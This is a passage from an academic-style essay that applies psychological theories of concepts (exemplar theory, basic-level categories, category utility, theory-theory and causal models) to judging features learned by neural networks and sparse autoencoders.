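Räz's other remedy, synthetic data, addresses the problem more directly. He suggests creating pictures labelled for intermediate properties as well as final categories. To separate planes from shiny tubes, a researcher could generate shiny planes, dull planes, shiny pipes and dull pipes. A plane detector should respond to both kinds of plane, and a shiny-tube detector should respond to shiny planes and shiny pipes. A few such pictures can reveal more about what a detector responds to than many photographs of airports. However, the method only works for alternatives that someone has thought of, and Räz acknowledges that researchers would need a principled way to choose the labels.

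### Exemplar theory and features A, B and C

As a test for features, exemplar theory requires a feature to respond to a new input in proportion to how closely the input resembles remembered members of a category, compared with members of other categories. Feature A, which fires on black-and-white stripes, passes easily because almost any new striped object will resemble a zebra, a pedestrian crossing or a referee's shirt that a person has already seen.

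Feature B fires when a person is close to railway tracks, and exemplar theory accounts for the variety of these scenes better than perceptual coherence or prototype theory. The commuter on the platform, the worker in the tunnel and the child in the snow can be separate exemplars, and a new scene needs to resemble only one of them. But the theory gives the right answers only if it puts most of the attention on the person's distance from the rails. Otherwise, an empty platform will count as similar to the commuter's platform, and a person on the tracks in a desert won't resemble any stored scene. B responds correctly in both cases, and the stored scenes alone don't explain why.

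Feature C fires on wet pavement, a wedding party and a close-up of a keyboard. Exemplar theory has trouble excluding it, because a category can be any list of examples. If c is large enough, every stored item resembles only itself, and the exemplar model reproduces any grouping. People could probably learn C the way Medin and Schaffer's participants learned their nine cards, and then predict that it will fire on another wedding. C does not match any concept that people already have, but someone who had memorised its examples could pass a test of predicting when it fires without knowing what the network uses it for.

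## The basic level and how specific a concept should be

A photograph of a robin also shows a bird and an animal. We can use the theories discussed so far to judge whether a feature matches one of these categories, but not to decide which of the three an explanation should use. People asked to name what they see usually say "bird", just as they call a desk chair a "chair" and rarely "furniture" or a "desk chair". Psychologists call this preferred level of generality the basic level. If we used it as a standard for features, we would prefer a feature that fires on chairs to one that fires on all furniture or only on desk chairs.

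### Evidence for a preferred level

In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) looked for this level in twelve experiments. In the first, 200 students had 90 seconds per name to list the attributes of things like furniture, chairs and kitchen chairs. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted only if at least six of them listed it. Seven judges then corrected the lists. In the second experiment, another 200 students described the muscle movements they make when using each object. A movement counted if at least four people put it at the same point in the same activity. The table gives the average number of shared attributes and movements at each level.

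| Category | Attributes: general | Basic | Specific | Movements: general | Basic | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instruments | 1 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 0 | 16.7 | 16.2 |
| Fruit | 3 | 8.3 | 9.5 | 4 | 21.3 | 20.5 |
| Tools | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 | 2 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| Clothing | 2 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 2 | 19.0 | 19.2 |
| Furniture | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 1 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
| Vehicles | 1 | 11.7 | 16.8 | 1 | 18.0 | 18.2 |

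Both counts rise sharply from "furniture" to "chair" and then almost level off. There is no way of sitting on furniture in general, but people sit on kitchen chairs and living-room chairs in much the same way. Vehicles are a partial exception, because people could list about five more attributes for a sports car or a city bus than for a car or a bus.

Shapes follow the same pattern, since people can recognise the average shape of a chair but not of furniture in general. Rosch and colleagues traced the outlines of 64 pictured objects and averaged them in pairs by drawing a line midway between the two outlines. When both outlines came from the same basic category, such as two chairs, participants named the object correctly for an average of 25 of the 32 drawings. When the outlines came from different kinds of furniture, clothing, vehicle or animal, participants identified the general category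 for only 11 of 32, and they did no better than chance when they didn't recognise either of the original objects.

People also recognize objects at the basic level first. Participants who heard a name and then saw a picture took 535 milliseconds to confirm a basic name, 591 for a general one and 659 for a specific one. When other participants named pictures freely, about 99% of their answers were basic names, even in a set where only specific names could tell the pictures apart. Three-year-olds asked to find the two pictures "of the same kind" among three were right 99% of the time when the pair was, say, two cats, but only 55% of the time when the pair was two different animals and the third picture was a vehicle.

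In 1982, Gregory Murphy and Edward Smith taught people made-up names for invented tools and found the same speed advantage for the middle level. The way attributes are distributed over categories can therefore produce the advantage even without the short, common names that basic-level categories tend to have, which might otherwise explain it.

### Why cue validity favours the most general category

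Rosch and colleagues explained the basic level in terms of cue validity, which is how reliably an attribute indicates a category. An invented world of ten pieces of furniture and ten animals shows the difficulty with this explanation. Five of the animals are birds, and one of the birds is a robin.

| Attribute | All 20 things | The 10 animals | The 5 birds | The robin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathes | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
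| Has feathers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Has a beak | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Has a red breast | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Everything with feathers is a bird and an animal, so the cue validity of feathers is 1 for both. For "robin" it is 1/5 = 0.2. Breathing has a cue validity of 1 for "animal", 0.5 for "bird" and 0.1 for "robin". The average cue validity over the four attributes is 1 for "animal", 0.875 for "bird" and 0.375 for "robin".

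The most general category can never lose this contest. Every bird is an animal, so whatever attribute f we choose,

P(animal | f) ≥ P(bird | f) ≥ P(robin | f).

Rosch and colleagues knew this and used a different total. They added up the cue validities of only the attributes that all or most members of a category share. Animals in the invented world share only breathing, which gives a total of 1. Birds share three attributes, for a total of 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5, and robins share all four, for a total of 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 1 = 1.5. "Bird" now has the highest total, but the result depends on how many members count as "most".

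The reverse measure, P(f | c), is the probability that a member of category c has attribute f. It has the opposite problem, because it is usually higher for more specific categories, whose members vary less. It averages 1 for "robin", 0.8 for "bird" and 0.525 for "animal".

### Category utility

In *Explaining Basic Categories*, Corter and Gluck (1992) proposed that a category is useful to the extent that knowing a thing belongs to it helps a person guess the thing's attributes.

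Suppose someone knows that a share P(f) of all things have attribute f, and guesses "yes" for that share of the things they meet. Such a person correctly guesses that a thing has the attribute with probability P(f) × P(f) = P(f)². If they learn that the thing belongs to category c, the probability rises or falls to P(f | c)². They can use this information only when a member of c turns up, which happens with probability P(c). The category's utility is therefore

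CU(c) = P(c) × Σ_f [P(f | c)² − P(f)²],

where the sum runs over all the attributes. An attribute that everything has contributes nothing, because people could have guessed it anyway.

P(c) for "bird" in the invented world is 5/20 = 0.25. Breathing contributes 1² − 0.5² = 0.75, feathers and beak each contribute 1² − 0.25² = 0.9375, and the red breast contributes 0.2² − 0.05² = 0.0375.

| Category | P(c) | Sum over the attributes | Category utility |
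|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.50 | 1.1325 | 0.57 |
| Bird | 0.25 | 2.6625 | 0.67 |
| Robin | 0.05 | 3.6225 | 0.18 |

"Bird" has the highest utility of the three names "robin", "bird" and "animal" because it is fairly informative and applies fairly often. "Robin" is the most informative but seldom applies, while "animal" applies often but gives little information.

The margin is small, and a different choice of attributes can change which concept has the higher utility. If we drop "has a beak", the utility of "bird" falls to 0.43 and that of "animal" to 0.47, which puts "animal" ahead. Goodman's objection to similarity applies here too, since the formula takes the list of attributes as given.

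Corter and Gluck tested the measure on fruit, furniture and musical instruments, using attribute lists from Rosch's experiment that Barbara Tversky and Kathleen Hemenway had published. The basic category had a higher utility than the categories above and below it in all nine cases. However, the test treated each broad category, such as fruit, as if it included everything. If everything is a fruit, learning that something is a fruit adds no information, so "fruit" automatically scored zero. When Corter and Gluck added an invented rival category that shared no attributes with the original, the basic level scored highest in only five of the nine cases. They point out that this exaggerates how distinctive fruit is, because other foods are also sweet. When the rival shared two of fruit's attributes, the basic level scored highest again for apples and peaches, but not for grapes. Category utility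 therefore explains well why a middle level can be best, but it identifies that level reliably only if we choose a suitable set of alternatives.

### Living things and experts

Rosch and colleagues expected "maple", "trout" and "eagle" to be basic, because anthropologists had found that many languages name plants and animals at about that level. Their students instead treated "tree", "fish" and "bird" as basic. The students gave 14 shared attributes for birds in general and only about two more for particular kinds. For artefacts, the basic level was the one the researchers had expected. The difference may arise because city students know little about nature. The Tzeltal Maya, a farming people in Mexico, commonly identify plants at the level of "oak".

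One of Rosch's participants had been an aeroplane mechanic. He listed many more attributes than the other students, and he pictured the undersides and engines of planes, where others imagined the top or the side. Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, followed this up by studying dog experts and bird experts with at least ten years' experience. In their own field, the experts listed almost as many new attributes for specific kinds, such as "robin" or "collie", as for "bird" or "dog", but in the other field they listed far fewer for specific kinds, as Rosch's students had.

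Expertise also changed the names people used. Bird experts gave the specific name for 74% of bird pictures, and dog experts did so for 40% of dog pictures. Outside their own field, the two groups together used specific names only 21% of the time. Tanaka and Taylor suggest that bird experts used specific names more often than dog experts because identifying species is central to birdwatching, whereas dog experts mostly train, groom or breed dogs of one or two breeds.

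Bird experts took about as long to confirm a name like "robin" (635 milliseconds) as to confirm "bird" (616). With dogs, they took 731 milliseconds to confirm the breed and 638 to confirm "dog". Tanaka and Taylor think expertise makes the specific level easier to reach rather than moving the basic level down. To an expert, dogs still have similar overall shapes, so "dog" remains basic by Rosch's test of shape. For most people, the broadest category whose members look alike is also the category that comes to mind first, but the experts' knowledge separates the two.

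An explanation of a model has to suit the category that comes to mind first, and so the right level depends on the reader.

### The names that models use

Vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and produce text, also tend to use basic names. In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) showed 28,250 photographs to Llama 3.2 Vision (11 billion parameters) and Molmo 7B-D and asked for a minimal description of the main subject. Llama's answers contained the basic name 60% of the time and Molmo's 52%. Both used it somewhat more for living things (64% and 55%) than for artefacts (58% and 51%).

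In a second run, the models had to name the kind of expert who would know about the object, claim to be one, and then describe the picture. Use of the basic name fell to 54% for Llama and 49% for Molmo. Sawyer and colleagues interpret this as the same shift Tanaka and Taylor found in people.

The evidence that the expert prompt shifts models to a more specific level is weaker than the evidence that they prefer the basic level. Sawyer and colleagues checked only whether an answer contained the basic name. An answer without it might be more specific, more general or wrong, so the drop in basic names doesn't establish that the models became more specific. The expert prompt also made the models use part of their 30-token limit to introduce themselves, which left less room for the description. The models' preference for the basic level is much weaker than that of Rosch's students, though the students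 named clear pictures of a few familiar objects and the models were tested on 565 categories.

The experiment tested the words models produce, not their internal features. A model could answer "dog" because people usually write "dog" in captions, even if its active latents distinguish collies from poodles. Researchers have to look at the features themselves to find out how specific they are.

### Splitting and absorption

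The size of an SAE's dictionary strongly affects how specific its latents are. A small dictionary may have one latent for birds where a larger one has separate latents for robins, ducks and birds of prey, a phenomenon called feature splitting. Patrick Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that latents are not canonical units of analysis, partly because they vary with the size of the dictionary (recounted in Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*). The researcher chooses the size before training, and that choice influences whether there will be a "bird" latent to find.

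*A is for Absorption* (2024) defines a hierarchy of features as one in which the parent fires whenever the child fires. If a large dictionary contained the whole taxonomy, a "bird" latent would fire on every bird, and a "robin" latent would also fire when the bird was a robin. SAEs often break this rule through absorption, in which the specific latent also represents the general feature, so the general latent doesn't fire.

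The SAE's training objective explains why. Suppose the network represents an ordinary bird by a direction b and a robin by b + r, where r represents what is special about robins. Let b and r have length 1 and lie at right angles. An SAE with one latent for b and one for r can reconstruct a robin perfectly by giving each a value of 1, and the penalty is 2λ. An SAE with a latent for the combined direction (b + r)/√2 can reconstruct the robin just as well by giving that latent alone a value of √2, and the penalty is only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the second solution, in which the "bird" latent does not activate for robins. Training similarly favours the combined latent in SAEs that cap the number of active latents, since it counts as one active latent instead of two.

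An analyst who sees a latent fire on sparrows, ducks and eagles will reasonably label it "bird". The label wrongly implies that the latent also fires on robins, which people consider among the most typical birds.

Some newer SAE designs build the concept hierarchy into the architecture. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), each general latent has its own small SAE, which runs only when the general latent is active. A latent for corgis can therefore fire only if the one for dogs does. *Digging Deeper* (2026) uses the same kind of gate. This rules out one form of absorption, but it gives the analyst no reason to prefer one of the two levels over the other.

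### Different runs, different latents

Even when its size is fixed, an SAE learns different latents depending on the random seed, which sets the starting values for training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents across seeds. They concluded that an SAE's latents are a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

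Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. They paired each latent from one run with a latent from another, choosing the pairs to maximize overall similarity. With suitable design choices, the average similarity was about 0.80, where 1 means identical directions. This is compatible with the 30% figure, which is a share of matching latents rather than an average similarity.

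Song and colleagues also used artificial data to study dictionaries of the wrong size. When an SAE had 160 latents for 80 true features, it recovered the true features well (0.95), but separate runs agreed less with one another (0.77). With more latents than features, several latents can match the same true feature about equally well, and each run learns different ones. An SAE with 80 latents for 800 features did worse on both measures (0.75 and 0.60).

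Gerasimov and colleagues tested which latents reappear across training runs. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2, a small language model, and counted two latents as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 46 degrees or less). They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and about 10% were unstable.

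The stable latents carried most of the signal for reconstructing activations and predicting the next word. Unstable latents fire less than half as often, so Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many of them to compensate, but this still did much less damage than switching off the stable ones. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents used the word "substring" 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable ones. Descriptions of stable latents more often mentioned phrases, grammatical roles or broader groups of meanings.

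Individual unstable latents rarely reappear, but together they cover much the same region of activation space in every run, so they are not just noise. In an artificial example, 80 features had directions of their own and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but each of the latents in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because there are many ways to divide up a plane.

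Stability is a useful filter. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, whereas automatic descriptions could still score well, as Heap and colleagues had also found. But stability doesn't identify a basic level, because these comparisons hold dictionary size fixed and splitting happens when the size changes. A "robin" latent could appear in every large dictionary and in no small one.

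### Could category utility choose the level?

Category utility looks like a natural way to choose among a dictionary's latents, though nobody seems to have tried it. We could treat the inputs on which a latent fires as a category. P(c) would be the share of all inputs in that category, and P(f | c) the share of the category's inputs that have attribute f. An analyst could then compare a general latent with the specific ones that split from it and keep whichever had the higher utility.

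Absorption would distort the comparison. In the invented world of 20 things, suppose the "bird" latent no longer fires on the robin. It now covers four things, and its utility is

0.2 × (0.75 + 0.9375 + 0.9375 − 0.0025) = 0.52.

This is lower than the 0.57 for "animal", so the procedure would choose the animal latent, even though the only change is in how the SAE divides up the animals.

The choice of attributes is a deeper problem. If people supply them, the measure will favour the level that suits people, whether or not the model uses it. If the attributes are the model's own outputs, such as the next word, the measure will favour latents that help predict what the model does. Using outputs may be more useful for checking a model, but it could favour a level of specificity that people don't use in their own thinking.

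Category utility also increases with frequency. With m attributes, a latent's utility can't exceed P(c) × m, so a latent that fires on one input in 10,000 will score close to zero. This makes sense for everyday vocabulary, where a word that rarely applies is of little use. But a safety examiner looking for a rare trigger that makes a model write insecure code needs a latent that fires this rarely. The examiner could give more weight to some attributes, but would have to know in advance which ones matter.

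### How many labels people can handle

A finer-grained dictionary gives readers more labels to deal with. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how many labels people can manage. Some methods at the time used more than a thousand labelled categories to explain image classifiers. The explanations in the study added up points for things in the picture. For example, a bed counted towards "bedroom" and a sofa counted against it.

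The researchers recruited 125 people online and divided them into four groups. Three groups marked which of 8, 16 or 32 labelled things were present in each photograph, saw the resulting scores for four kinds of scene, and guessed which kind the model had chosen. The fourth group saw example photographs instead of labels.

| Explanation | Labelled things recognised | Median time per photograph | Model's answer predicted |
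|---|---|---|---|
| 8 labels | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 labels | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 labels | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

People took more than twice as long with 32 labels as with 8, and their predictions were no better. Most participants preferred 8, 16 or 32 labels even when they could see that longer explanations were correct more often, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32. The figure is rough, since participants could choose only among 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and they knew little about machine learning. A developer looking for a fault might accept more. Still, the SAEs in Gerasimov's main experiment had 64 latents active on every word, so even a one-word input would exceed the recommended limit by a factor of two.

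Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a network's activations and found that "bathroom" was easier to detect than "toilet", "shower" or "bathtub", the concepts that were supposed to explain it. An explanation in terms of finer pieces is therefore not necessarily closer to how the network reaches its answer.

### Where features A, B and C have no basic level

Rosch and colleagues limited their claims to concrete objects, and none of the three invented features stands for a kind of object. Feature A fires on black-and-white stripes. We could place it in a series from "pattern" to "stripes" to "black-and-white stripes". Most people would probably say "stripes", which would make A slightly too specific. But stripes have no overall shape and nobody uses them with a characteristic movement, so two of the tests that identified "chair" as basic don't apply.

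Feature B fires when a person is close to railway tracks, which is a relation between things. A person near any hazard is a broader situation and a commuter at a platform edge is a narrower one, but the experiments on chairs and birds give no reason to think that people prefer one level of specificity over the others. Müller's participants did rate exact matches above generalisations, but they may have done so because of what they thought the system's task was.

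Category utility can still compare B with narrower and broader features. Suppose that 20 of 100 photographs show danger, and that B fires on 10 of these and on nothing else. If danger is the only attribute we care about, B's utility is 0.1 × (1² − 0.2²) = 0.096. A narrower feature that fires on only two of those ten photographs, both of commuters on a platform, scores 0.019. A broader one that fires on all 50 photographs with people in them, 12 of which show danger, scores 0.009. B is therefore at the best level of the three for someone who only wants to predict danger. If they also want to predict the scenery, five more attributes found only in the two platform photographs would be enough to give the narrower feature a higher score than B.

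The inputs that activate feature C have nothing nameable in common, so C has no place in any taxonomy and can't be called too general or too specific. If people choose the attributes, C's category utility will be close to zero, because knowing that C is active hardly helps anyone guess what is in the picture. But C may score well if the network's answer counts as an attribute, because removing C changes the answer.

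## Theory-theory and causal knowledge

Category utility, like similarity and typicality, starts from a list of attributes but doesn't explain where the list comes from. Murphy and Medin thought that people's theories do much to determine which attributes are included, and argued that a category coheres because people can explain why its members belong together. The general view, called theory-theory, holds that concepts are, or are embedded in, small explanatory theories of their domain.

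Murphy and Medin used plums and lawnmowers to illustrate the need for a theory, in a passage that Bloch-Mullins (2018) quotes in *Bridging the Gap between Similarity and Causality*. The two share an unlimited number of properties, such as weighing less than 10,000 kilograms, not having existed ten million years ago, and not being able to hear well.

A theory picks out the properties that matter by linking them to one another. For example, people believe that birds nest in trees because they can fly. Rehder suggests in *Causal Categorization with Bayes Nets* that an animal that nests in trees but can't fly may therefore seem a less plausible bird than one that does neither, like an ostrich, even though the ostrich has fewer typical attributes.

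*The Role of Similarity in Natural Categorization* (Hampton, 2000) gives a clearer example from medicine. Doctors often know a new illness only as a syndrome, a cluster of symptoms, and patients with only a few of the symptoms are borderline cases. Once researchers find the cause, such as an infectious organism, doctors can test for it, and a patient is borderline only if the test result is unclear. The symptoms are the same as before, but doctors now have a reason to group the patients together.

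Most people's theories are much less detailed than this. For Margolis and Laurence, a theory can be any set of principles that people use to make sense of things as they classify them, including common-sense biology. Many people also assume that animals of one kind share a hidden nature, even if they don't know what it is. Medin and Andrew Ortony called this tendency psychological essentialism. Someone may believe that a tiger's genes make it a tiger but know nothing else about genetics. Their theory then contains only an "essence placeholder".

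### Animals that change their appearance

If people classify animals by a hidden nature, changing an animal's appearance shouldn't change its category. According to the video journal JoVE, the psychologist Frank Keil tested this by telling children stories about transformations. In one, a raccoon ended up black with a white stripe and implanted glands that made it smell like a skunk. In another, a tyre became a shoe. Keil then asked the children what each thing was now.

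Younger children tended to accept that the raccoon had become a skunk, while older children more often insisted it was still a raccoon. Children of all ages readily accepted that the tyre had become a shoe. Keil concluded that children begin by classifying things by similarity and gradually replace this with something more like a theory. The age of this shift seems to depend on the task, since *To Be or Not to Be* (2026) cites several studies in which four-year-olds already relied more on internal than external properties to classify natural things.

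Lance Rips (1989) gave adults a similar problem. In one story, an accident turned a bird-like creature into an insect-like one. Participants judged the result more similar to an insect, but slightly more likely to be a bird. When the same sort of change was part of the creature's normal development, like a caterpillar's, they judged the young form more similar to a bird but more likely to be an insect. The cause of the change affected how they classified the creature, which similarity alone can't explain.

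Hampton doubted the result because Rips had asked each participant about similarity, typicality and membership together, which may have encouraged them to give different answers. He and Zachary Estes ran three new experiments. When participants answered only one kind of question, the difference disappeared, and most of them classified the creature by its looks, even though its offspring were bird-like again. When participants answered both kinds, the difference came back, but the membership answers were around 50%, as they would be if people were guessing. In another study, Hampton described an animal whose parents were both zebras but which looked and behaved just like a horse after a special diet. Only a third of participants said it was really a zebra.

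These results count against the idea that adults always look for a hidden nature. They are weaker evidence against theory-theory in general, because people may have no settled theory about animals that turn into other animals.

### A disc between a coin and a pizza

In Rips's best-known example, he asked people to imagine a round object with a diameter halfway between the largest quarter they had seen (a US 25-cent coin) and the smallest pizza. By Hampton's account, people found it about equally similar to both, whereas *Dissociation between Categorization and Similarity Judgments* reports that they rated it more similar to the quarter. In both accounts, they thought it more likely to be a pizza. A natural explanation is that people know a mint makes every quarter the same size, while a cook can make a pizza any size.

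Hampton replied that people have seen many quarters and pizzas, and could simply have noticed that pizzas vary more, without knowing about mints. Lisbeth Fried and Keith Holyoak had shown in 1984 that variability alone can have this effect. Their participants, who had no causal knowledge to help them, learned to recognise the work of two invented abstract painters, one more variable than the other. They tended to assign a design midway between the two to the more variable painter.

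Edward Smith and Steven Sloman also had trouble replicating Rips's result and suggested that it might occur only under special conditions. *The Differential Effects of Causes on Categorization and Similarity* answers them with an experiment that directly varied the causal links between attributes. Causal knowledge affected categorisation much more than it affected similarity, even though the items had many typical attributes and participants didn't have to think aloud. This result supports theory-theory better than the disc does, because variability isn't an obvious alternative explanation.

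### When an item has the effects without the cause

Woo-kyoung Ahn proposed that people give an attribute more weight the earlier it comes in a chain of causes. If A causes B and B causes C, an item without A should seem a worse member of the category than an item without B, and an item without C should seem the best of the three. Bloch-Mullins reports that Ahn and colleagues found this causal-status effect in several tasks, including free sorting, rating how good an example something is, and judging similarity. The similarity result complicates the contrast between theories and similarity, because causal knowledge can also change what people find similar.

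Rehder's causal-model theory is more precise. It holds that people judge an item by how likely the category's causes were to produce its particular combination of attributes. The theory uses three probabilities:

- c, the probability that a member has the cause
- m, the probability that the cause, when present, produces a given effect
- b, the probability that something else produces the effect

When the cause is present, the effect is missing only if both routes fail, so the effect's probability is 1 − (1 − m)(1 − b). Without the cause, the probability is b.

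One of Rehder's invented categories was Lake Victoria Shrimp. In a simplified version with three attributes, a high level of the nerve-signalling chemical ACh causes a long flight response and a fast sleep cycle. If c = 0.5, m = 0.8 and b = 0.2, each effect has a probability of 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.84 when the cause is present and 0.2 when it is absent.

| Shrimp | Typical attributes | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
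| High ACh, long flight, fast sleep | 3 | 0.5 × 0.84 × 0.84 = 0.353 |
| High ACh, long flight, normal sleep | 2 | 0.5 × 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.067 |
| Normal ACh, long flight, fast sleep | 2 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.020 |
| Normal ACh, normal flight, normal sleep | 0 | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.320 |

A prototype that weights the attributes equally gives the two middle shrimp the same score, because each lacks one attribute. Under causal-model theory, the shrimp that has both effects but lacks their cause, ACh, is less than a third as likely as the one that has ACh but lacks an effect. A prototype theorist could explain this difference by giving ACh more weight, but no set of positive weights can explain why a shrimp with none of the typical attributes should be a better member than one with two.

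Rehder tested the theory on 108 students, in three equal groups. All of them learned four attributes of an invented category. One group also learned that the first attribute caused the other three, and another learned that the first three each caused the fourth. The control group learned only the attributes. Students had to pass a test on the material without an error before rating all 16 possible combinations of attributes from 0 to 100. The table compares the single-cause group with the control group.

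| Item | Single-cause group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and all three effects | 90.8 | 75.6 |
| Cause and two effects (average) | 63.8 | 69.9 |
| No typical attributes | 60.0 | 70.7 |
| Cause alone | 44.5 | 67.0 |
| Three effects without the cause | 39.4 | 67.6 |

As the theory predicts, the item with three effects but no cause scored lowest of these, below the item with no typical attributes. The theory also predicts that a second cause adds less than the first, because one cause is enough to explain an effect. The group that learned about three causes of one effect fit this prediction. When the effect was present, their average rating rose from 26.3 with no causes to 56.8 with one, but only to 73.8 with two.

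The design favoured causal knowledge, however. Participants saw no examples of the categories, so they could not compare the items with members they remembered. The control group's ratings all fell between 65.6 and 75.6, which suggests that without the causal story people had little idea how to judge the items. Rehder notes that examples had little effect in a related study that varied both the theories and the examples. But both studies used invented categories, and someone who has met hundreds of dogs may rely on examples much more.

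Psychologists also disagree about whether causal depth or the fit between a combination of features and the causal links matters more. In Rehder's experiment, the shared effect carried more weight than any of its three causes, the reverse of what causal status predicts. *The Development of Causal Categorization* reports that children relied mainly on whether combinations fitted the causal links. Adults did too when causes always produced their effects, but causal depth also influenced them when causes only sometimes produced their effects.

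The wording of the question matters too. *Modulating the coherence effect in causal-based processing* reports that fitting combinations had a larger influence when participants judged whether an item was consistent with a category than when they judged whether it was a member. These judgments can differ for a three-legged dog, which has an unlikely combination of attributes for a dog but is still much more likely to be a dog than anything else. Rehder's formula gives the probability of the attributes given the category, but membership may depend instead on the probability of the category given the attributes. Marchant, Quillien and Chaigneau (2023) designed three experiments to separate these possibilities, using categories with one cause and one effect.

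### How much theory do people have?

People may know less than theory-theory assumes. Hampton points to most people's "deep ignorance of most domains" and argues that most concepts are based on similarity most of the time. He reanalysed McCloskey and Glucksberg's data on 17 everyday categories and found that typicality predicted most of people's yes-or-no answers about category membership. For animals, birds, fish and insects, some of the exceptions reflected technical knowledge, such as knowing that a whale isn't a fish. Technical knowledge made no reliable difference for artefacts such as furniture and vehicles.

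Defenders of theory-theory can reply that a placeholder is enough, because people can assume that something inside an animal explains its appearance without knowing what that something is. Bloch-Mullins adds that people infer missing causes from general knowledge or from similar domains. But Margolis and Laurence point out that theories with very little detail can't distinguish concepts. If someone believes only that genes make cats and dogs what they are, their theories of the two look the same.

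Hampton suggests instead that his participants ignored the zebra's parents because nothing depended on the answer. When the answer matters, people do care about causes. A £20 note is real only if it came from the official printer, however perfect it looks, and people defer to experts who can find out. The answer also matters to an examiner checking a model for dangerous behaviour, so shallow everyday theories are not a good reason to accept shallow features in a safety check.

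Theory-theory also doesn't easily explain how people recognise a bird in a fraction of a second, apparently without reasoning about its genes. Margolis and Laurence accept that theory-theory suits considered judgments better than quick ones and doesn't explain why some members of a category seem more typical than others. Even so, theories may influence which visible signs people use. Rehder and Kim (2009) taught adults pairs of invented categories and found that a visible attribute counted for more when a hidden, defining attribute caused it. People could therefore classify quickly by appearance while using causal knowledge to decide which visible attributes matter.

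The word "theory" is also vague, and Bloch-Mullins uses teenagers as an example to show part of the problem. Suppose someone believes that hormones make teenagers roll their eyes and slam doors. The theory doesn't specify how many eye rolls are enough, so it can't explain why Jack, who rolls his eyes three times an hour, counts as a teenager and Jill, who does it once an hour, doesn't. Experiments like Rehder's don't reveal this gap because they describe each attribute as present or absent. Bloch-Mullins concludes that people need similarity to apply a theory and need a theory to decide which similarities matter.

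It is also unclear which beliefs belong to the theory. If all of them do, learning one new fact about birds changes the concept of a bird, and no two people share it. The philosopher Paul Churchland tried to avoid this problem by proposing that two neural networks have similar concepts if the relative positions of their activations form similar patterns. Margolis and Laurence object that the pattern doesn't determine what its points stand for. In Churchland's example, a network learned a typical face for each of four families from photographs, but the four points would have the same arrangement if they stood for something else. Churchland also relied on causal links to the outside world, but Margolis and Laurence argue that those links alone then determine what the points stand for.

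### A test for domain knowledge

The experiments suggest a test that avoids some of this vagueness, because an analyst has to state the relevant causes in advance. A feature counts as a concept if the model uses it as part of a causal picture of the domain. The test has three parts:

1. Change the surface of the input but leave the cause intact. The feature should stay active, as older children's judgments stayed the same when the raccoon's appearance changed.
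2. Remove the cause but keep the surface. The feature should switch off, or at least respond much more weakly, as Rehder's participants lowered their ratings for items that had the effects without the cause.
3. Change the feature's value inside the running network. The model should revise its inferences about causally related properties and leave unrelated ones alone.

Feature B, which fires when a person is close to railway tracks, passes the first part because it stays active when we replace summer with snow, a platform with a tunnel, or a commuter with a child.

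The second part depends on which concept we are testing. If it is "a person close to railway tracks", we can keep the person, the rails and the station but move the person well away from the edge. B switches off, so it passes. If it is "a person in danger from a train", we have to remove the danger but keep the person beside the rails, for instance at a disused station where no trains run. B still fires, because we stipulated that it responds to closeness in any scene, so it fails as a concept of danger. A network that rarely saw disused stations in training could make this mistake without losing much accuracy.

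For the third part, we need a network that outputs more than "safe" or "dangerous". Suppose it also outputs whether the line is in use and an estimated probability that the person will be hurt. We show it someone in a field far from the tracks and raise B artificially. The table gives two invented results.

| Line | Estimate before raising B | After, with a causal picture | After, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
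| In use | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Closed | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

In both cases, B strongly affects the output when the line is in use, so only the closed line distinguishes them. If the network connects closeness to harm *through trains*, its estimate of harm should not rise when there are no trains. If the estimate rises anyway, B just pushes the output towards "dangerous".

Other questions could test the direction of the causal links. A train driver sounds the horn because someone is close to the tracks, so raising B should increase the probability the network assigns to a horn sounding. Adding to the text that the horn is broken should then lower that probability, but not the probability that the person is still there. A network that had learned only that horns and people on tracks occur together might lower both.

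Passing the third part therefore takes much more than showing that a feature affects the output. Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic, has a well-known feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts how researchers fixed this feature at ten times its maximum value, which changed what the model wrote, and concludes that the model actively uses the feature. The change is good evidence that the feature affects the output. To find out whether the feature is part of a causal understanding of bridges, researchers would also have to check, for example, whether raising it changes the model's predictions about traffic when a cable snaps.

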